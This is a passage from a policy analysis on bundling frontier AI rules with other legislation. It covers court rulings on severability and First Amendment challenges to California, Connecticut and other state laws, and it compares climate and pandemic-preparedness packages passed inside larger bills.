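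The same three judges took a similar approach less than three weeks later in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California's AB 587 made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, such as hate speech. The judges found that this requirement failed strict scrutiny and suggested that the state could have asked only whether a company moderated such content. The law professor Eric Goldman doubted that this would be constitutional either (Goldman 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*), so drafters can't assume that the narrower rule would survive a challenge. The judges left the fate of the other provisions to the lower court, but the state settled in February 2025, giving up the reports on content categories and keeping the duty to post terms of service.

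### The nearest test of a safety framework

xAI's suit over training data comes closer to frontier rules than any case about children. California's AB 2013 makes developers of publicly available generative AI publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the company claims violations of the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Its Fifth Amendment argument is that the state would take its trade secrets without paying for them.

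On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed, and *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide by the nonprofit policy group CAIDP, dates xAI's opening brief to May 15 and California's response to July 15. A week later, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief defending transparency laws (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

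If the Ninth Circuit decides that requiring even a factual summary of training data is unconstitutional, requirements to publish safety frameworks will be very vulnerable to challenge, since frameworks contain more opinion. A win for California would be less conclusive, because a court could uphold the summary requirement and still reject a framework requirement.

xAI also sued Colorado over its 2024 AI act. Its commerce clause argument, described in the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), was that the act covered any AI system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever the company built or used it. A frontier developer could say the same of SB 53 with more force. It can remind only Utah's teenagers that they are talking to a machine, but it can't easily run one safety program for Illinois and another for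 Texas.

The argument is still unlikely to succeed. In a 2023 case about California's pork rules, the Supreme Court refused to invalidate a state law merely because it changed how people did business elsewhere. The three state frontier laws are also similar enough that a company complying with one already does much of what the others require.

### Where the Justice Department has stepped in

In January 2026, an internal memo on the Justice Department's AI litigation task force listed interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations among the task force's grounds for suing states, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

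When the department joined xAI's Colorado suit in April, however, it relied on neither. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reports that it invoked equal protection, because the act required companies to guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promoted diversity. Frontier rules contain no similar exemption. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed rules after Colorado had replaced the act.

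In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department backed xAI even though bans on fake intimate images are among the most popular AI laws.

None of these suits concerns a frontier statute. OpenAI and Anthropic would be awkward plaintiffs because they supported the state frontier laws, but xAI has challenged three AI laws in three states and could challenge a frontier law too.

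### When a law is really several laws

A court ruled against California's election-deepfake laws on two grounds that have little bearing on frontier AI rules. The legislature passed the laws in 2024 as separate bills. AB 2839 banned people from distributing certain deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, sued. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 but left in place a rule on spoken disclosures in audio recordings. In August 2025 he ruled against AB 2655 under Section 230 and against AB 2839 under the First Amendment.

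*Kohls v. Bonta*, the challenge to California's deepfake rules, put none of the state's other 2024 AI laws at risk because each was a separate statute. If the legislature had combined them all in one statute, the judge would have had to decide which of the other provisions could survive without the deepfake rules.

### How judges decide what survives

Federal judges use state law to decide whether part of a state statute can stand alone. California's test has three steps, and the surviving provisions have to pass all of them.

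1. Grammar: can a judge delete the invalid part whole without affecting the wording of the rest? In the Design Code, several provisions referred explicitly to the unconstitutional reports, so they fell too. One gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before the state could sue.
2. Function: can the state still enforce the remaining provisions? The Code also set up a working group on children's data, which could make recommendations whether or not companies wrote reports.
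3. Volition, meaning what legislators would have wanted: if they had known that only part of the law would stand, would they have preferred that part to nothing?

A severability clause creates a presumption that the rest of a law survives when a court strikes down one part, but that presumption can be rebutted. The Design Code had no such clause, and the judges didn't treat its absence as a reason against severing the invalid parts.

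The third step has caused the most trouble. NetChoice argued that legislators would never have passed the Code without the 90-day grace period, because the bill became law only after they added it. The trial judge agreed and blocked the entire Code. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the same three Ninth Circuit judges were unconvinced, because the amendments that added the grace period had also exempted broadband providers and changed other rules, so the timing couldn't show which change got the bill passed. They sent the question back to the trial judge without answering it.

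The law's supporters had therefore won most of the appeal but had no clear path to enforcement. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the state had agreed to temporarily pause enforcement during the previous round and the Code could remain unenforceable for some time.

The third step is awkward for anyone who passes frontier rules through a vote trade. In the earlier example with three legislators, the package passes although each bill would fail alone. If a court struck down the child-safety bill and asked whether the legislature would have passed the frontier bill by itself, the answer would be no. Judges rely mostly on a law's text, stated purpose and drafting history, so they might never learn of the trade. But challengers could quote a sponsor who told reporters that one chapter won the votes for another.

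Severing a provision can also be simple. California's SB 976 limits personalized feeds for minors and requires platforms to hide the number of likes on posts by default, and a platform can change one of these settings without changing the other. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a different Ninth Circuit panel found the rule on likes probably unconstitutional but severable. In August 2026 a judge again refused to block the limits on feeds (Field 2026, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*).

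### Why whole laws are harder to strike down since 2024

A challenger can ask a court to protect particular companies from a law (an as-applied challenge) or to strike the law down in general (a facial challenge). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida's and Texas's social media laws, the Supreme Court made facial challenges under the First Amendment more demanding. The challenger has to work out everything the law regulates, identify which applications are unconstitutional, and show that these substantially outweigh the rest.

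NetChoice's challenge to California's Design Code as a whole failed because the judges required a catalog of everything the law covers, though they acknowledged that this might be unrealistic. The Code covers businesses whose online services children are likely to use, and California argued that these could include ride-hailing, ticket sales and payment apps. NetChoice had concentrated on companies that publish content.

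The Florida case shows how much time the requirement adds. Masnick (2026), a writer who covers internet law, reports that in June a judge sent the case toward trial, five years after first finding the law unconstitutional.

A broad law is therefore harder to strike down as a whole than it used to be, but *Moody* gives less protection to a duty that raises the same problem in every case. A court blocked the Design Code's reporting requirement in 2024 because every covered company had to make the same judgment about harmful content. The judges added that a state can't protect such a provision "by bundling it with other, separate provisions" that raise no First Amendment issue.

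In 2026, despite *Moody*, the judges also kept five of the Code's vaguer rules blocked, including a ban on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users' choices. The rules depended on terms such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, which could mean anything from sexual exploitation to "hurt feelings."

### The test applied to one plan for children and catastrophes

If Nebraska or Illinois had passed its bill requiring a single plan for public safety and child protection, NetChoice could have challenged the child-protection half. The bill would have required a chatbot company to explain which conversations could harm minors and how it would prevent them, which is close to a requirement the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2024. The state would have replied that a chatbot's answers are the company's own product. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects those answers.

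If the state lost, the frontier half would face California's three steps:

- Its grammar would depend on the drafting. If one sentence creates the plan and separate paragraphs list its contents, a judge could delete the paragraphs on children. If the subjects share a sentence, she might have to strike the whole duty, along with any penalty or whistleblower clause that refers to it.
- It would probably pass on function, since a developer can plan for cyberattacks without planning for chatbots.
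- On legislators' wishes, the state could cite a title and findings that mention public safety. NetChoice could reply that the sponsors had joined the two subjects because neither was enough alone.

Utah's HB 286 would have been safer from such a challenge because its plans were separate. Its shared clauses relied on one defined term, so a judge could have struck the child-safety half of that definition and left the rest of the law in effect.

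Combining the subjects in a single duty might also help the plan survive a facial challenge, because under *Moody* NetChoice would have to compare the plan's unconstitutional uses with its lawful ones, including the lawful frontier uses. This probably wouldn't save the plan, because few companies train frontier models and many run chatbots. A chatbot company could also avoid the comparison by bringing an as-applied challenge, although a ruling limited to chatbots would leave the frontier half in force.

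A bundled law also attracts different plaintiffs. Developers that accepted frontier AI rules have little reason to sue over them, but the trade group NetChoice regularly sues over children's online safety laws.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a court blocks the frontier rules for their own flaws and a 50 percent chance that it blocks the child-safety rules. If the child-safety rules fall, suppose the frontier rules fall with them 5 percent of the time in a package and 30 percent of the time in a fused bill. The frontier rules then survive 90 percent of the time alone, 88 percent in the package and 77 percent in the fused bill. Delay would add to the damage, since a rule that a court blocks for three years and then restores would still have been out of force for those years.

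### The test applied to Connecticut's chapters

The social media chapter may be the part of Connecticut's SB 5 most vulnerable to a court challenge. By default, it limits minors to an hour a day of personalized feeds. A federal court has blocked a Virginia law that limited children under 16 to an hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changed the setting. Connecticut's rule is narrower because it covers feeds rather than the whole app.

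Judges elsewhere have been friendlier to such laws. Besides the California rulings on feeds, a June 2026 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Ohio favored that state's law on minors and social media. Masnick and Gellis (2026) attack the decision as a victory for "moral panic". None of these decisions binds a court in Connecticut.

If a Connecticut court blocked the one-hour limit, the frontier chapter would very likely survive, because it sits in its own section with its own definitions, and its channel for employees' warnings doesn't depend on the social media rules. The social media chapter also began as a separate bill, which is good evidence that legislators didn't see the subjects as inseparable. Under a general Connecticut statute, if part of any act is invalid, the rest stands.

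The start dates also help the whistleblower rules survive a challenge to the limits on feeds. The rules took effect in October 2026, over a year before the limits, so they should already be working if a judge considers the limits.

The frontier chapter is also hard to challenge directly, because it mainly restricts how employers treat their staff, which is conduct rather than speech, and the notice it requires is factual.

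### Single-subject challenges

A single-subject challenge can bring down frontier rules that have no flaw of their own, because it targets how the legislature passed the bill. A severability clause may not save them. Illinois's supreme court struck down an entire act in 1997 because it had combined criminal law with a fee on fuel, but in 2000 Minnesota's supreme court removed a wage rule from a tax bill and left the rest in force.

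The risk of losing the whole law is greatest when rules are added to an unrelated bill as a rider. If an Illinois sponsor attached frontier AI rules to a colleague's unrelated bill, a court could strike down both under the state's single-subject rule. Connecticut's package is safe from such a challenge because the state has no single-subject rule.

### Drafting against the risk

Passing separate statutes is the surest protection, but that gives up whatever votes the bundle would have gained. Sponsors who need the bundle can still reduce the risk:

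- **Duplicate the machinery.** Each subject should have its own definitions, reporting duty and penalties, even if the text repeats itself. The Design Code lost its grace period because that clause depended on the reports.
- **State what the legislature wants.** A severability clause should name the chapters, and the findings should explain why each is worth having alone. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit thought the trial judge might have given the Code's findings too little weight.
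- **Ask for facts.** Companies can report test results, incidents and safeguards without giving opinions on which speech is harmful.
- **Define companies by their users.** Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, advises legislators to identify covered businesses by the makeup of their audience. She filed a brief in support of the Design Code for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.
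- **Give the frontier chapter an early start.** Its duties can then begin before a court considers the more contested chapters.

The state's lawyers also have to be willing to keep enforcing a law during a challenge. In December 2026, after Meta, TikTok and Google sued over a new California law limiting social media features for children under 16, the state refused to pause it, arguing that the companies had waited too long (Atkins 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

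Partners in a vote trade may want the opposite of a severability clause, one that voids both halves of the law if a court strikes down either. This would prevent one side from keeping its rules after the other side lost theirs. But a successful lawsuit against the child-safety half would also end the frontier rules, so supporters of the frontier rules should agree to the clause only if the child-safety half seems as likely as their own to survive a court challenge.

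## What happened to risk-reduction measures passed inside climate and public-health packages?

Congress passed four of the six measures described here, usually after cutting something from them. Small bipartisan measures did best, especially when leaders attached them to a must-pass spending or defense bill. Only the AIM Act, a 2020 law on refrigerant gases, has put lasting duties on private companies, and most of those companies wanted it.

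### A refrigerant law that industry wanted

Air conditioners and refrigerators use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that warm the planet far more per ton than carbon dioxide. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut HFC production and consumption to about 15 percent of the 2011–2013 average by 2036. *U.S. Enacts HFC Phase-Down Law as Part of COVID Relief Bill*, an article on the trade site R744, describes the Act's backers as a coalition of business and environmental groups.

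Manufacturers had practical reasons to support it. Global markets were already moving away from HFCs, and the EPA had no express authority over the gases, according to *The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act* (2021), an overview by AHRI, the equipment makers' association. Some US chemical companies also sold the replacements.

Senators Tom Carper, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the HFC bill in November 2019 and offered it as an amendment to an energy bill the next March. The energy bill stalled within days, partly because senators disagreed over the amendment. Industry wanted the federal rules to override stricter state rules, and many Democrats didn't. According to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Phasing Down HFCs*, Carper, Kennedy and John Barrasso, the committee's Republican chairman, reached an agreement on September 10, 2020. In December,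 Congress included the bill's text in a law that combined $1.4 trillion in regular spending with $900 billion in COVID relief.

Industry lost most of the fight over preempting state rules. ACHR News' *Congress Approves HFC Phasedown Plan in Omnibus Bill* reports that the final version overrides state rules only for selected uses outside heating and cooling. A contractors' association was disappointed but hoped that a national schedule would discourage states from writing their own.

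The HFC phase-down is still law. The EPA estimated that it would prevent emissions equivalent to 4.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide through 2050, nearly three years of emissions from US power plants. In March 2025 the agency said it would reconsider a related rule that restricts HFCs in particular products. The EPA's *Powering the Great American Comeback Fact Sheet* (2025) cites concerns about the rule's deadlines and scope. The agency can reopen that rule by itself because the act allows such restrictions but doesn't require them, whereas Congress wrote the phase-down targets into the act.

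### Two climate bills that tried to do much more

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as Waxman-Markey after its House sponsors, would have capped most US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It also had rules on renewable electricity, buildings and appliances.

Its sponsors won votes through concessions. They gave away about 85 percent of the early permits, put the agriculture department in charge of credits for farmers who cut emissions, and barred states from running their own cap-and-trade programs from 2012 through 2017. The House passed the bill 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 without a floor vote on a cap.

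Waxman-Markey never became law, which left states free to act. California started its own cap-and-trade program in 2013 and still runs it.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 put about $370 billion into climate and energy, mostly as tax credits for clean power, electric cars and home improvements, rather than raising energy prices. Democrats combined this with drug-price negotiation, health insurance subsidies and a minimum tax on large corporations. They used a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate and passed there 51 to 50.

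Before the climate package passed, Sen. Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, made them drop a $150 billion program that would have paid utilities for adding clean power and fined those that fell behind. That removed one of the few real requirements the package placed on companies, although a fee on methane leaks from large oil and gas sites stayed in.

Three years later Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of the act. The July 2025 budget law, from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws, ended the credits for electric cars in September and most credits for home improvements in December. It phased out credits for new wind and solar projects early and delayed the methane fee by ten years. It kept the credits for nuclear power and carbon capture, along with drug-price negotiation.

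The 2025 repeal of energy credits passed in 2022 is a hard case for the theory that subsidies create their own defenders. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to protect energy credits that companies in their districts were using. Nearly all of them then voted for the budget law, which repealed the credits and extended the tax cuts that were their party's main goal. Bundling, which had helped pass the credits, also helped repeal them.

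### One pandemic bill got through and another didn't

The PREVENT Pandemics Act became law inside the December 2022 spending package. Sekar (2023), in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, a report for Congress, calls it the first set of cross-cutting reforms on pandemic policy since COVID-19 began. The Senate health committee had approved a version 20 to 2 that March, but the package was more divisive, passing 68 to 29 in the Senate and 225 to 201 in the House, according to the AAMC, an association of medical schools.

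The first item in the Senate HELP Committee's *PREVENT Pandemics Act* was a comprehensive review of the response to COVID-19. Negotiators dropped the review from the final law, although many members had wanted an inquiry like the one into the September 11 attacks. They kept a new White House office for pandemic preparedness and a requirement that the Senate confirm the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

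The office got its first director in the summer of 2023. In 2025, the second Trump administration left it almost without staff, which did not require Congress to repeal anything. The confirmation rule was harder to ignore, and the Senate confirmed a CDC director under it that July. But the rule only gave the Senate a say in her appointment, and the president fired her within a month.

The second pandemic measure was a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) of 2006, which authorizes many of the federal programs that prepare for health emergencies. Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), and many of its provisions expired in September 2023.

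Because Congress had always renewed the act, members tried to use it for other purposes. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wanted it to expand the government's power to deal with drug shortages, while the Republican chair insisted on handling shortages separately (Axios, *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics*, 2023). The committee split along party lines on the question. Rep. Chip Roy had also led members of the conservative Freedom Caucus in opposing a floor vote unless the bill cut funding and set up a commission on vaccine liability (Axios, 2024).

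The renewal had another chance to pass in December 2024, when congressional leaders put it in a stopgap spending bill. Serebrov (2024) reported in *Congress wrapping up US spending bill as clock ticks down* that the package ran to more than 1,500 pages, only about 100 of which dealt with the stopgap. The next day President-elect Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk condemned it, according to BioCentury's *Trump, Musk sink spending bill, which aimed to extend pediatric review vouchers* (2024). They objected mostly to the package as a whole, and the House never voted on it.

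A smaller bill failed on December 19. The bill that passed the next day extended some PAHPA authorities through March but, as ASTHO's *December* (2024) notes, didn't reauthorize the grants that help states and hospitals prepare. Congress then extended several provisions to September 2025. Congress can keep funding programs after their authorization lapses, so they didn't all stop, but it last fully renewed PAHPA in 2019, before COVID-19.

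Another rider from the same package eventually became law. The December package would have extended a program that lets drug companies earn a voucher for faster review of another drug by developing treatments for rare childhood diseases. Mondaq's *Congress Rallies To Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026) reports that Congress extended the program 14 months later in a February 2026 spending law. As for PAHPA, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) announced a new preparedness bill with a Republican partner that November. Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

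### A catastrophic-risk law inside the defense bill

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the closest of the six to frontier rules in subject. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2022 to make the government assess threats that could severely harm civilization or cause human extinction. Their list included pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists the abuse of AI as a potential emerging risk.

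The committee approved the bill by voice vote in August, and it became law in December inside the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. On the way it lost its central institution, as a comparison with the enacted text in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* makes clear:

| Subject | Senate bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, with a new interagency committee | The secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the disaster agency |
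| Whether the government could keep working after a catastrophe | Separate report to Congress | No separate report |
| Warning and detection systems | The assessment reviews whether they work | Not on the list of topics |
| Forecast of how risks will change | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Repeat assessment | None when introduced; every 10 years in the committee's version | Every 10 years |

The rows on warning systems and forecasts compare the law with the bill as introduced. An October amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2022) already omitted the interagency committee and the separate report, but ExecutiveGov's *Sen. Rob Portman Details Homeland Security Provisions in FY23 NDAA* still listed an interagency committee among the defense bill's contents. Someone who counted enacted riders would miss these cuts and record this one as a complete success.

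The law required the first assessment by December 23, 2023. The research organization RAND (2024) produced it, and according to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, it was published around the end of October 2024, roughly ten months late. The next one is due in 2033.

The bill contained almost nothing to oppose because it put no duties on companies or states, and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to have no effect on direct spending. By 2022, federal law already covered catastrophic risk from new technology, but only as a subject for officials to study.

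### Does bundling make voters like climate policy more?

Supporters of the Green New Deal, a proposal to combine climate policy with jobs, housing and health care, argued that this would win over people who don't think of themselves as environmentalists. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested this on 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019. In each of two experiments, every respondent saw three pairs of invented packages and chose one from each pair. The researchers assigned the contents of the packages at random to estimate how much each item changed a package's chance of being chosen.

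| Item in the package | Compared with | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | No economic program | +12 |
| Affordable housing | No social program | +11 |
| Unionized clean-energy jobs | No economic program | +10 |
| $15 minimum wage | No social program | +9 |
| Free college tuition | No social program | +8 |
| Government health insurance | No social program | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | No economic program | +6 |
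| Government spending of $500 billion a year | $100 billion | −9 |
| Household energy costs up $35 a month | Up $10 | −12 |
| Household energy costs up $55 a month | Up $10 | −21 |

Costs to households had the largest effects in the experiment. If the effects add up, a job guarantee would cancel the damage from raising the monthly cost from $10 to $35.

People in the experiment had to choose one package from each pair, so half of all packages won by design. The 12-point gain means that packages with a job guarantee won more often than packages without one, but it doesn't show whether most people would support either. The experiment also can't show how a legislator would vote.

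Adding government health insurance or free college raised Democrats' support and lowered Republicans', while Republicans seemed indifferent to adding affordable housing or the minimum wage. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020), two members of the same team, wrote in an essay that bundling expands support "even among Republicans", which is more than their published results show.

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, found no gains in support from bundling. In 2021 they asked 2,521 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, to rate four climate policies. One group rated the policies alone, and four other groups rated them bundled with something else. Ratings ran from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

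| Added to the climate policies | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| Economic redistribution, such as higher taxes on the rich | 0.00 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 |
| A pause on new EPA regulations | −0.08 |

Neighboring answers on the scale were a third of a point apart, so even the largest drop was only about a quarter of the distance between two answers. The pause on regulations lowered support among liberals and the social justice measures lowered it among conservatives, and neither raised support in the other group.

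The two studies' results differ partly because participants were asked different questions. Bergquist and colleagues had people choose between packages with stated costs and sponsors, while Marshall and colleagues had people rate each policy without either. In the recent study of symbolic climate measures, easy measures made costly ones more acceptable, which is closer to the 2020 result. I'd trust the rating experiment more on whether bundling raises approval, and the choice experiment more on which parts of a package people like.

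Two of the bundles in the 2024 study resemble AI proposals. Better infrastructure, like child safety, was popular across party lines, but adding it to climate policies did not increase support for them. Pausing EPA regulations resembles preemption because it offers relief from some rules in return for others. Adding the pause lost existing supporters and gained no new ones, much as the Great American AI Act lost unions and safety groups. But the people who want preemption are mostly legislators and companies, and neither study surveyed them.

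### Which features went with success?

| Measure | Text agreed well before the package | Industry | Public attention | Must-pass vehicle | Cost visible to voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM Act | Yes | Mostly in favor | Low | Yes | No | In force |
| Waxman-Markey | No | Divided | High | No | Yes | Died in the Senate |
| Inflation Reduction Act | No | Divided | High | No | No | Passed, then partly repealed |
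| PREVENT Pandemics Act | Yes | Little opposition | Low | Yes | No | In force, with its office nearly empty |
| PAHPA renewal | No | Little opposition | Low | Yes | No | Dropped from the package |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Yes | Not affected | Low | Yes | No | In force, in a weaker form |

The features occur together so often that six cases aren't enough to show which mattered most. The cases also aren't a random sample, since quiet failures rarely become well known. The PAHPA renewal and the Inflation Reduction Act are the most informative because each had only some of the features.

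PAHPA was dropped from a must-pass bill even though it had drawn little public attention. The three measures that passed in such bills had bipartisan texts at least three months before Congress voted on the package. Members were still fighting over PAHPA in 2024, and leaders released their deal three days before government funding expired. An earlier agreement wouldn't have saved PAHPA that week, but it might have allowed PAHPA to pass in 2023. The Inflation Reduction Act passed without any agreement between the parties and lost many of its credits when the other party took power.

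Prior agreement is what frontier AI rules most clearly lack at the federal level. Committees had already approved PREVENT and the catastrophic-risk act when leaders added them to larger bills, but by November 2026 the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors hadn't agreed on a revised text.

Industry support exists among the largest AI developers, which have accepted disclosure and, in Illinois, audits. But frontier developers' support for a federal law probably depends much more on its preemption clause than equipment makers' support for the AIM Act did. Equipment makers had reasons to want that act even without broad preemption, because their export markets were changing anyway.

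AI now gets substantial public attention, so Krutz's finding on heavily covered bills counts against packaging anything as prominent as an emergency power to halt a model. Small measures could still pass quietly, such as an amendment to the 2022 law requiring a yearly catastrophic-risk assessment for AI.

**A must-pass vehicle** is available every year, and the chip export riders suggest that AI measures can win a place in one.

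Hidden cost is the feature that best fits frontier rules, since households would pay almost nothing for them. But in the 2019 experiment, popular additions helped most by offsetting a package's cost to households, so frontier rules need them less.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The measures that passed most easily, the two health laws and the catastrophic-risk act, are weak precedents for frontier AI rules because they told federal agencies what to do, not companies. They suggest that Congress would readily fund a frontier AI office or order a study, but they are little guide to whether it would require audits or impose fines. The AIM Act, which regulates companies, is a better comparison, but officials can count tons of gas and check them against a schedule. They can't measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe in the same way, so a frontier law would leave much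 more to an agency's judgment. The EPA has reopened the part of the AIM Act that depends on its judgment.

PAHPA's programs could outlive their authorization because Congress kept funding them, but a company's duty to report incidents would end on the day it expired. Under a three-year limit like the one in the Great American AI Act, any group that could delay a renewal could therefore end the rules. The limit would also encourage others to attach demands to the renewal, as they did with PAHPA. The draft's preemption would expire at the same time, but this would protect the rules only while developers still wanted the preemption.

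AI also changes faster than refrigerants. The AIM Act's 15-year schedule suits an industry that replaces its equipment slowly. In the 22 months between the catastrophic-risk act and its first assessment, OpenAI released GPT-4 and its competitors caught up. By the next assessment, in 2033, developers will have released and replaced several more generations of models.
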